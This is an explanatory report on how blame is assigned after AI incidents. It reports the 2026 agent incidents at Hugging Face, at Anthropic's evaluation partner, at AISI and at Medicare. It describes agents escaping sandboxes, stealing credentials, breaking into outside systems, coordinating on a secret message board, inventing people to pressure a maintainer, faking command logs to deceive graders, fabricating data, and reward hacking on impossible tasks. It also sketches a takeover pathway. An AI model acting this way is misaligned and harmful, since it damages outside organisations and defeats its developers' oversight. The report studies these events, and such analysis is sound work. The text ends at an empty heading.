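# Misalignment, misuse, malfunction, negligence or foreign attack: how a serious AI incident would be given a cause

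## What is contested when an AI incident is given a cause

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes or contributes to harm. After a serious one, the company that built the system, its customers, the injured, regulators, politicians and outside researchers all offer explanations. Most name one of five causes: misalignment (the system did something its makers did not intend), corporate negligence, a fault in software or configuration, human misuse, or attack by a foreign adversary. Each cause implies a different culprit and a different response. People can disagree about the cause, who is to blame and what to do next even when all their factual statements are true.

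Take an invented case. A company that supplies software to hospitals runs an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, without a person approving each one. The agent keeps drug-dosing records consistent with one another. Over one weekend it corrupts several thousand of them, and eleven patients receive the wrong dose before a nurse notices. Five sentences about that weekend are all true:

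- The agent, told to clear a list of mismatched records, overwrote the doses themselves, which nobody at the company had asked for or wanted.
- The company had stopped paying a pharmacist to review dose changes, although one of its own engineers had warned in writing that this was dangerous.
- A configuration update on Friday evening connected the agent to the live database instead of a test copy.
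- A manager had set the agent to making the mismatches disappear before an audit, a use that company rules forbade.
- A foreign intelligence service had altered the drug reference file from which the agent took its new doses.

### The five frames

A causal frame is an account of an event that picks out one cause, and with it a culprit and a remedy. Each sentence in the list is the start of one.

Misalignment means an AI system acting towards ends, or by means, that its developer or user did not intend. The manager wanted a list of entries gone and expected the agent to close them, but the agent changed the doses. Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable organisation would take against a foreseeable harm. The engineer's written warning matters because it shows that somebody foresaw this harm. A malfunction is a failure of software or a setting to do what its designers specified,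 with no human or machine purpose behind it. Misuse is harm caused by a person deliberately using an AI system for a harmful or forbidden purpose. A foreign attack means that a hostile state, or a group working for it, attacked the system, corrupted it or directed it at victims.

The last two frames overlap, because a spy who steers somebody else's agent is misusing it. The foreign adversary frame differs mostly in that ordinary police and courts cannot reach the culprit, so another part of government has to respond. Misalignment and fault also overlap, since an engineer could reasonably call the agent's readiness to overwrite doses a bug. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine the company undoing Friday's update and giving the agent a similar list a month later. If the agent would overwrite the doses again as soon as it had access, the bad setting only gave it the opportunity, which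 suggests misalignment.

Negligence differs from the other causes because it is compatible with any of them. A company can be careless about how its agent behaves, about its updates, about its managers and about foreign spies. Calling an incident negligence is often a claim about who should have stopped it, more than a rival account of what went wrong.

### The but-for test and the choice of a cause

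Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. They apply it by imagining that one condition was absent and everything else was the same, then working out whether the harm would still have happened.

Without the manager's order, the agent would have had no list to clear that weekend. If the agent had closed the entries without changing the doses, no record would have changed. Without Friday's update, the changes would have gone to a test copy. A reviewing pharmacist would have caught them before they reached a ward. If the reference file had been accurate, the overwritten doses would have been correct and the episode a harmless irregularity. All five conditions therefore pass the test, but so do many that nobody would mention, such as the date of the audit or the hospitals' decision years earlier to buy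 from this supplier. The test is good at ruling out events that made no difference, such as an outage in the billing system the same weekend, but it cannot rank the conditions that remain.

The test can also exclude real causes. If a second manager had given the same order an hour later, removing either order alone would not have prevented the harm, so neither order would pass the test, which is absurd. Lawyers have supplementary tests that resolve cases like this, but those tests don't rank the five conditions.

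In *Toward a Useful Concept of Causality for Lexical Semantics*, the computer scientist Hobbs (2023) distinguishes a "causal complex", the complete set of events and conditions necessary for an outcome, from a "cause", a makeshift notion that people use in everyday reasoning, where they never have the complete set. The makeshift notion is nonmonotonic, which means that new information may overturn a conclusion drawn with it. "The update did it" is a sensible conclusion on Monday morning, when only the update log is available, but it may have to be withdrawn on Thursday, when somebody opens the reference file.

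Cause selection means choosing, from the complex of conditions that were all needed for an outcome, the one to call the cause. In Hilton's *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991), the choice depends on counterfactual reasoning and on contrast cases, the other situations with which the speaker compares the one that went wrong. This largely explains why sensible people give different answers about the hospital records. Someone who asks why things went wrong this weekend, when the same agent had run without trouble for months, will notice the update. Someone who compares this supplier with a more careful one will notice the missing pharmacist. Someone who asks why the agent changed doses when it could simply have closed the entries is already close to calling the cause misalignment. All of them have their facts right, but they are making different comparisons, which they seldom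 state.

The cause people name also depends on their purpose. In their review of research on causal judgment, Alicke et al. describe a shift from treating the ordinary person as an "intuitive scientist" to treating him as an "intuitive lawyer". The second view derives from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré (1959) and stresses the aspects of causal influence that bear on responsibility. How well it fits the public is a question for experiments on blame, but it plainly fits much of what happens after an accident. An engineer and an injured patient's lawyer may both be entirely honest and still name different causes, because the engineer looks for the condition she can repair and the lawyer looks for the one that somebody had a duty to prevent.

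### Why people fight over the choice

If several conditions pass the but-for test equally well, whoever gets one of them accepted as *the* cause gains an advantage. The classic account is political scientist Deborah Stone's "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989). Stone starts from the idea that people treat a hardship as a public problem only once they see it as something human beings caused and could change, rather than as accident or fate. In a later book, quoted and summarised in Warnement's *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (2015), she describes conflicts over causal stories as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". Advocates use causal stories to assign blame, identify victims, give certain people standing as "fixers" and create new political alliances.

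The cause given to an incident also affects who is expected to fix it. If the hospital incident was a configuration fault, the natural people to fix it are the supplier's own engineers, which leaves the company in charge of repairing its own product. If it was an attack by a foreign adversary, the job falls to intelligence agencies, and if it was misalignment, to researchers who study how AI systems come to behave as they do. Each group has a reason to believe the explanation that makes it useful, even without any wish to deceive.

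Stone also holds that causal theories in politics are "neither right nor wrong", which is too strong for incidents of this kind, because a foreign service either altered the reference file or did not. Her remark is best kept for the choice of which true condition to call the cause, since evidence does not settle that choice.

She sorts causal stories into four kinds, which the textbook section *Developing Causal Stories* lists as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. Accidental stories attribute the harm to luck or nature, as with a hurricane, and blame nobody. In intentional stories, somebody knowingly caused the harm. The other two kinds lie between these. In a mechanical story, a person's will works through an intermediary that has no judgement, and in an inadvertent story, a deliberate act has a result that nobody sought. Misuse and foreign attack are intentional stories,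 negligence is usually an inadvertent one, and a malfunction is close to an accident. Misalignment fits badly because the agent's conduct looks purposeful but no human had that purpose. An audience that has only these four categories may well treat it as an accident, which leaves nobody to blame and gives the weakest case for new rules.

The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote about the text that carries the kind of story Stone describes. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as picking out certain parts of a situation and making them "more salient", that is, easier to notice and remember, so that the text favours a particular definition of the problem, diagnosis of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. A given text need not perform all four functions. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news. Journalists picked out certain civil wars as problems, identified communist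 rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and commended American support for the other side. A reader who accepted that the rebels were the cause was already close to accepting American support as the remedy.

Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984) as evidence that this kind of selection influences people. They told subjects that a disease would probably kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. When told that the first would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22 percent of another group chose it when told that 400 people would die under it. The wording made a large difference, but the experiment concerned a choice between gambles. It is therefore only a loose guide to how far naming a cause would shift opinion about a real event, where people have loyalties and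 other sources of news.

Entman puts as much weight on what a frame omits. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, war at once or sanctions with war likely later. The frame left out negotiation, so criticism based on it had little chance of influencing policy. Similarly, none of the five AI frames draws attention to the hospitals, which had let one supplier's database become the only record of what their patients should receive. Labels can also frame the incident, since someone who calls the weekend a "glitch", a "hack" or a case of "rogue AI" has selected a cause before offering any evidence for it.

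*Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) argues that after a major emergency, officials and their critics try to escape blame, build up their political capital and defend the policies they already favoured. This leads to a "framing contest" over what happened, who was responsible and what lessons follow. Drawing on 15 such contests, the paper distinguishes the effects on office-holders and institutions from the effects on policies. The supplier's chief executive could resign over the dosing records without any legislature changing a rule about AI agents, or keep his job while a legislature changes the rules. Legislators also don't have to agree on a cause before they act, because they can vote for the same bill for incompatible reasons.

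### What each frame's holders expect

Safety advocates, the people and groups who campaign for policy to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, are among those who would contest the cause of an AI incident. The table lists the stakes as the proponents of each frame would see them.

| Frame | Culprit named | Who gains | Who loses | Remedy that follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment | The AI system, and the training methods behind it | Safety advocates; alignment researchers | Developers of the most capable systems and their investors | Limits or pauses on training and release; outside testing; alignment research |
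| Corporate negligence | The company that built or ran the system | Injured people and their lawyers; regulators; more careful competitors | The company, its managers and its insurers | Damages, fines, legal duties of care, audits |
| Software or configuration fault | A component, a setting or an engineering process | The company, if the matter stays technical; the rest of the industry | Anyone seeking wider regulation | A patch, better testing, tighter control of updates |
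| Human misuse | The person who gave the order | Developers, whose product did as it was told; police and prosecutors | The user; other users, who face closer checks | Prosecution, identity checks, monitoring, restricted access |
| Foreign adversary | A hostile state or its agents | Defence and intelligence agencies; domestic developers who present themselves as national assets | The accused state; supporters of international agreements on AI | Sanctions, export controls, state help with security |

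These are expectations, and later evidence may not support them. A company that emphasizes a configuration fault to make the incident seem minor may give a plaintiff proof of carelessness. Safety advocates could win the argument that misalignment was the cause, and the government could then fund more research without restricting training. The columns for gains and losses also describe interests, and a party's interest in a claim is not evidence against it.

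### Who did it, and why

Disputes over the cause of an AI incident often mix up actor attribution, which is identifying who or what carried out the harmful actions, and causal explanation, which is explaining why the actor did it. The explanation can stay in dispute long after attribution is settled. The AI agent incidents that companies disclosed from July 2026 onward require both.

In the hospital case, the database log shows that the agent's account wrote every altered dose. By Monday afternoon nobody doubts that the agent was the actor, but all five frames remain possible. The log is consistent with an agent that will clear any list by whatever means it has. It is equally consistent with an agent that normally stops and asks, but this time found text in the altered file telling it to go ahead. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) works through examples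 in which two stories fit one description and people's intuitions about the cause differ sharply between them. Halpern resolves these by adding variables to the description until it fits only one of the stories. Here the missing variable is what the agent does when the file contains no such text, and the log of one weekend does not show that.

The foreign adversary frame requires investigators to show that a second actor altered the reference file and to establish who it was. If the false doses turn out to be a typing error by the file's publisher, the frame fails. The misalignment frame doesn't require this step, because the log already identifies the agent. Its whole difficulty is finding evidence of why the agent did what everyone agrees it did.

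## The AI agent incidents of 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI agents under test at several organisations broke into outsiders' computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Most of the agents were in cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and so what it could do for a hacker. Developers usually run these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from outside systems. They also switch off the filters that stop the public from using the model to hack, because the filters would hide what it can do.

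The developers, the victims and the outside investigators agree on nearly everything below. Their disagreements are mostly about why the agents acted as they did.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and others on a research model of similar size that it never meant to release. Both models had reduced safeguards.

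In its technical report, OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July, when agents used a flaw in one of the few services open to them to reach the public internet. The next day an agent took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the application later became a base for the attack. On 10 July another agent found login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed online. From 11 to 13 July the agents combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live systems on which the site runs. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the whole attack from 9 to 13 July, as Hugging Face does, while OpenAI counts only the last three days as the compromise of live systems.

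Once inside, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and gained full control of at least one machine. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories, took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging platform, and copied some private data that users had stored on the site. Forlini reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

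Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not identify the model that powered it. The company thought it could be either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both explanations, which involved an outsider using somebody else's model, were wrong.

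OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents that had gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI system. These matches largely settled who the attacker was. An internal OpenAI team had seen related behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July alerts did not grasp its significance.

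On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had carried out the attack, which it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* adds that a day earlier the company had described a separate case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. A week after the admission, OpenAI said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read the contents of the remaining two.

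The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the attack mainly to the unreleased research model and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best figures for the number of agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had set up a shared message board. Between 8 and 13 July these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, so only a small minority took part.

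Wijk and colleagues spent a combined six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. They did not investigate the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network or check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before it came out.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. It began on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest of the six was in April.

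An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the evaluations involved. Each gave Claude a fictional scenario and instructions to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so these models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

In the first case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

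In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry from which programmers install code. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In the third case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

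Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two that it managed to reach at first had not noticed anything.

The first search had missed a fourth incident. In August, while assembling records for METR to examine, Anthropic's staff found more runs with open internet access. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September. By then it had widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, using automated filters to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. In September, Anthropic also changed its diagnosis of the first three incidents, but not its finding that Claude had carried them out.

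### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Its incident differs from OpenAI's because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so that they could download tools and the test would resemble what a capable human attacker could do. AISI also had the developers' filters switched off. None of the agents escaped the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems.

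AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers a single evaluation, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Those proportions, about 21 percent and 3 percent, are unusual in this record because the other disclosures give no usable count of the times an agent could have misbehaved but did not. They still need careful interpretation, because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not fully independent. That agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which agents in later runs found and used.

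In that main effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI tools to run the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. They have found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. AISI says that in several cases the agent failed only because a person was alert.

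### The Medicare portal and other cases

The best-known intrusion outside a hacking test took place in Australia early on 19 June, local time. An OpenAI agent given the ordinary task of researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

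The damage was small, as the portal held aggregate statistics and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Ministers objected more strongly to OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency that runs Medicare first looked at the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Australians learned of it on 24 September.

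At first the government knew of three other sites that the agent might have touched, and Marles said that those contacts looked entirely normal. By the time OpenAI executive Jason Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in October, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five Australian government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. That is far more than the number of victims anyone has named.

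Other cases are less serious or less well documented. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* mentions six further instances of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in mid-September. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) classifies 18 incidents from that year. In one, an OpenAI model that had to find county earnings data logged in with somebody's leaked access key. When it failed to get the data, it made up nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. In others, agents probed public data services for weaknesses after their normal requests had failed, but without success.

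The evidence about Google is thin. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, mentions in passing that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It does not name the companies or describe any harm. It also presents the episode as the first of its kind, which cannot be right if Anthropic correctly dated its fourth incident to January.

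Disclosure did not follow the order of events. The earliest of the main incidents was among the last to become public.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester identified it | When it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters third-party systems | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Three other Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
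| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
| Agents in AISI's evaluation target real people and projects | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems without help. The Medicare agency and at least two of the companies in the Anthropic cases learned from the developer that their systems had been breached. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the Medicare breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

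### The harm, and how far it went

The agents in these disclosures entered systems without permission, stole credentials, copied private data and, in the Opus 4.7 case, deleted records. The disclosures report no deaths, injuries or physical damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines that the agents had compromised and replace the credentials they had taken. In October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar behaviour.

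Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, so the damage did not spread to the people who download and build on them. An agent did alter one of the company's private code repositories, but the change never reached the live product. Adrien Carreira, a co-author of Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

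OpenAI nevertheless described the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot", a term for an incident short of catastrophe that could persuade people that a larger danger is real. That seems a fair description of what the agents could do, but the attack is much weaker evidence of how people would argue over a serious incident, because so little was at stake for the victim. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the same announcement in which OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the two companies then investigated together. If eleven patients had received the wrong dose, as in the invented hospital case, their families, the hospitals' insurers and perhaps a prosecutor would have had reasons to contest facts that these two companies settled between themselves within days. No recorded incident comes near a mass-casualty event, so nobody has yet seen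 how the companies, or anyone else, would behave after one.

The record also can't show how often each kind of cause occurs. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that their collection contains only behaviour that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. They also left out incidents in which a person had directed the AI system to do harm, so the collection will contain little misuse however common misuse is. Nearly all of their 18 incidents come from training, testing or research. Only one involved an agent in ordinary public use, which published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence that this agent was acting on its own.

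## The case for misalignment as the cause

The simplest argument for misalignment is that the Hugging Face attack had no human attacker. "No human directed this intrusion," Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan wrote six days after OpenAI's admission, in *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, used the same fact to rule out misuse. "The AI itself was the attacker," he wrote in a post quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams.

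A malfunction has no attacker either, so the lack of one can't show that misalignment was the cause. Proponents also claim that the agents chose means their makers did not want, and later evidence supports this claim. Wijk and colleagues found that the test instructions told each agent to exploit one specified vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail. The agents also recorded doubts in their chain of thought, the text a model generates while working out what to do next. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent calls the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then cites the goal of finding a solution as a reason to continue. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

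The agent's task in the Medicare breach was to research public spending on medicine, so critics' fair objection that a hacking test encourages hacking doesn't explain that breach.

### How rewarding success can teach an agent to cheat

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The grader mostly checks the result and often can't detect whether the model got there the way the developer intended.

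During training, a model eventually gets a high score in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Training then reinforces that method like any other that scores well. It may also reinforce a broader habit, such as searching the surrounding computer system for something useful whenever a task gets difficult. When the model is later given a new task that it can't do honestly, the habit reappears, and the model can now use whatever skills it has acquired since.

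OpenAI found examples of this when it reviewed its training records. One agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original, although it could test inputs against a hidden copy. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, pasted the original into its answer and received a high reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a social media site inside its test environment, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control over the machine, used the browser to give itself the same control, and changed the time directly, for which it also received a reward.

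The second agent's task shows why impossible tasks matter. If a task has no honest solution, every attempt that scores is a cheat, so training on it can teach only cheating, unless the grader also gives credit for stopping and reporting the problem. OpenAI concedes that, at the scale of its training, it struggles to ensure that every problem is solvable as intended. ExploitGym had the same defect. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger allowances for reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board.

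According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about how the scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Most of the agents involved weren't after the answers. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to compute the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified vulnerability. OpenAI had never installed that check, so the computed answers would have passed. This fits the reward-based explanation well, since the agents spent days on how they would be scored and very little time on the skill the test was meant to measure.

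The case is weak on the link between training and the attack. OpenAI reports that probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, but says only that this may have contributed. The agreed scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the case depends on OpenAI's account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

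### An assigned goal and a goal of its own

This explanation doesn't require a system to form a goal of its own. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the future of AI, made that point to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*. He thought the models stuck to the goal they had and pursued it in the cleverest way available. He saw no sign that they were pretending to pursue their assigned goal while pursuing a different one.

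When an agent cheats on its assigned task, its developer can hope to correct it by rewarding better conduct and testing whether the cheating stops. But good conduct in a test proves little if the agent has a hidden goal, because the agent may behave well just to pass.

Evidence published in August makes the distinction less clear. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, for example by trying to take down their own target program to see what would replace it. OpenAI thinks this kind of collaboration spread from exercises in which it had trained agents to work in teams. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues also found faked records of commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, although in the cases they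 saw, the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The claim that the agents never strayed from their task is therefore no longer quite right, but nothing in the published record suggests a secret plan against their developer.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason to expect such mixed behaviour. He argues that training on task success instils goals at several levels: finishing the task at hand, repeating the kinds of action that were rewarded before, and gaining abilities that help with almost any task. His example of a repeated action is a harmless habit of GPT-5.1 that nobody had assigned. On about 5 percent of unrelated requests, the model silently used a calculator to add one and one, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use.

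### What better containment would leave in place

Better containment would probably have prevented the attack. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of a security start-up who considers such testing normal, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI should probably have found a way to cut off its test machines completely from the outside world. Those who blame misalignment can agree and still argue that the agents would have kept their tendency to cheat. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the safeguards on a released model to police and prisons, which a society needs when upbringing has failed. OpenAI had switched those safeguards off, so on this view the test showed how the model itself was inclined to behave.

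There is evidence that the tendency is widespread. CNAS cites a METR finding that at least one in six of leading models' successes on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. It also cites AISI evaluations in which every leading model cheated or tried to. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* draws on more than three thousand examples of reward hacking outside laboratories. The worst cost thousands of dollars, and the post argues that the losses are small only because people still give these systems small jobs.

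The best evidence against misalignment as the cause comes from OpenAI. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The tendency evidently depends a great deal on circumstances, so it is too simple to treat it as the model's underlying character. But even a hundredth of the original rate matters when a company launches tens of thousands of agents. As a rough illustration, a hundredth of the 700 agents that joined the attack is seven, and a single agent started the main message board.

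Agents are also easier to contain in a test than at work. A test agent can do without the internet, but an agent that looks after hospital records has to be able to change them. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, yet the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about, and more capable models will probably find more of them. It is harder to predict whether the tendency itself will persist as models improve. OpenAI says it is expanding training in which agents earn rewards for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If that works, the argument for misalignment will be somewhat weaker.

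### The dispute over "rogue"

Much of the public argument was about the word "rogue". Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, wrote that there had been no "rogue" agent, because ExploitGym systems exist to get round internet restrictions and break into servers. In his account, a language model only generates text, a control program called a harness prompts it for a plan and carries the plan out, and everyone in the field knows that the plans can be odd. He thought the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, similarly told Scientific American that someone asked the agent to do something and it did it by cheating.

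In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström answers another cybersecurity professor, Oli Buckley, who had warned that the word "rogue" gives the models motives for which there is no evidence. Häggström mostly accepts Buckley's description of events and agrees that the models never replaced their objective with a new one. But the same is true of the AI in the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, which is told to make as many paperclips as possible and pursues that objective until it causes a catastrophe. Häggström argues that if the paperclip machine "didn't go rogue" either, the phrase can't also mean that there is no need to worry. Alexander makes the same comparison in reply to people who say that the AI was only doing what it was told: "that's how misalignment was always going to work".

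Part of this dispute is about the definition of "rogue", which more evidence about July won't settle. Buckley takes going rogue to mean that an AI adopts its own agenda, and the agents did not go rogue in that sense. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended. Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites, reserves it for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Alexander counts the Hugging Face case as mere misbehaviour by that standard.

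The claim that the system did what OpenAI built it to do is wrong if it means that the agents stayed within their instructions, which allowed them to exploit only the specified vulnerability. It may well be right if it means that the agents did what their training had rewarded, but that is the misalignment argument in different words. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in a post quoted by Common Dreams that talk of "rogue" AI leads people to confuse autonomy with "faulty reward functions". Alexander also blames a faulty reward function.

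Newport also dismisses the idea that a language model could develop malicious intent. Even if he is right, that doesn't weaken the case, because Häggström, Alexander and CNAS don't allege malice. They disagree with him about what happens next. Newport attributes the attack to a company running an unpredictable system without enough care, and he notes that programmers who use similar tools watch them closely. Häggström thinks the same relentless pursuit of a goal will become more dangerous as systems become more capable. Incidents in closely supervised work would help to resolve this factual disagreement.

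### The attack as a warning shot

Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the attack a "quintessential warning shot" in comments quoted by Common Dreams. He asked what more evidence anyone needs, short of a significant real-world incident, that catastrophic risk from AI is real.

Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she at first wrongly expected a few separate escapes and an attempt to steal answer keys. She now thinks the incident feels more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to an AI takeover. Such a takeover would begin with agents running secretly inside an AI company, which she expects agents to be able to set up within about six months. She also doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because agents could use the same log-tampering methods against human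 investigators.

Cotra has read transcripts that few people outside OpenAI have seen, so her judgement should be taken seriously. But "more than halfway" to a takeover is an impression, because nobody has a way to measure that distance. Some of the published reasoning is also evidence against her view. A few agents left the message board after describing the attack as unethical, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But as *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal* points out, none of them told a human. The attack is strong evidence that agents like these will sometimes break rules they have recognised, but much weaker evidence about how far that could go.

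### The remedies, and who gains from them

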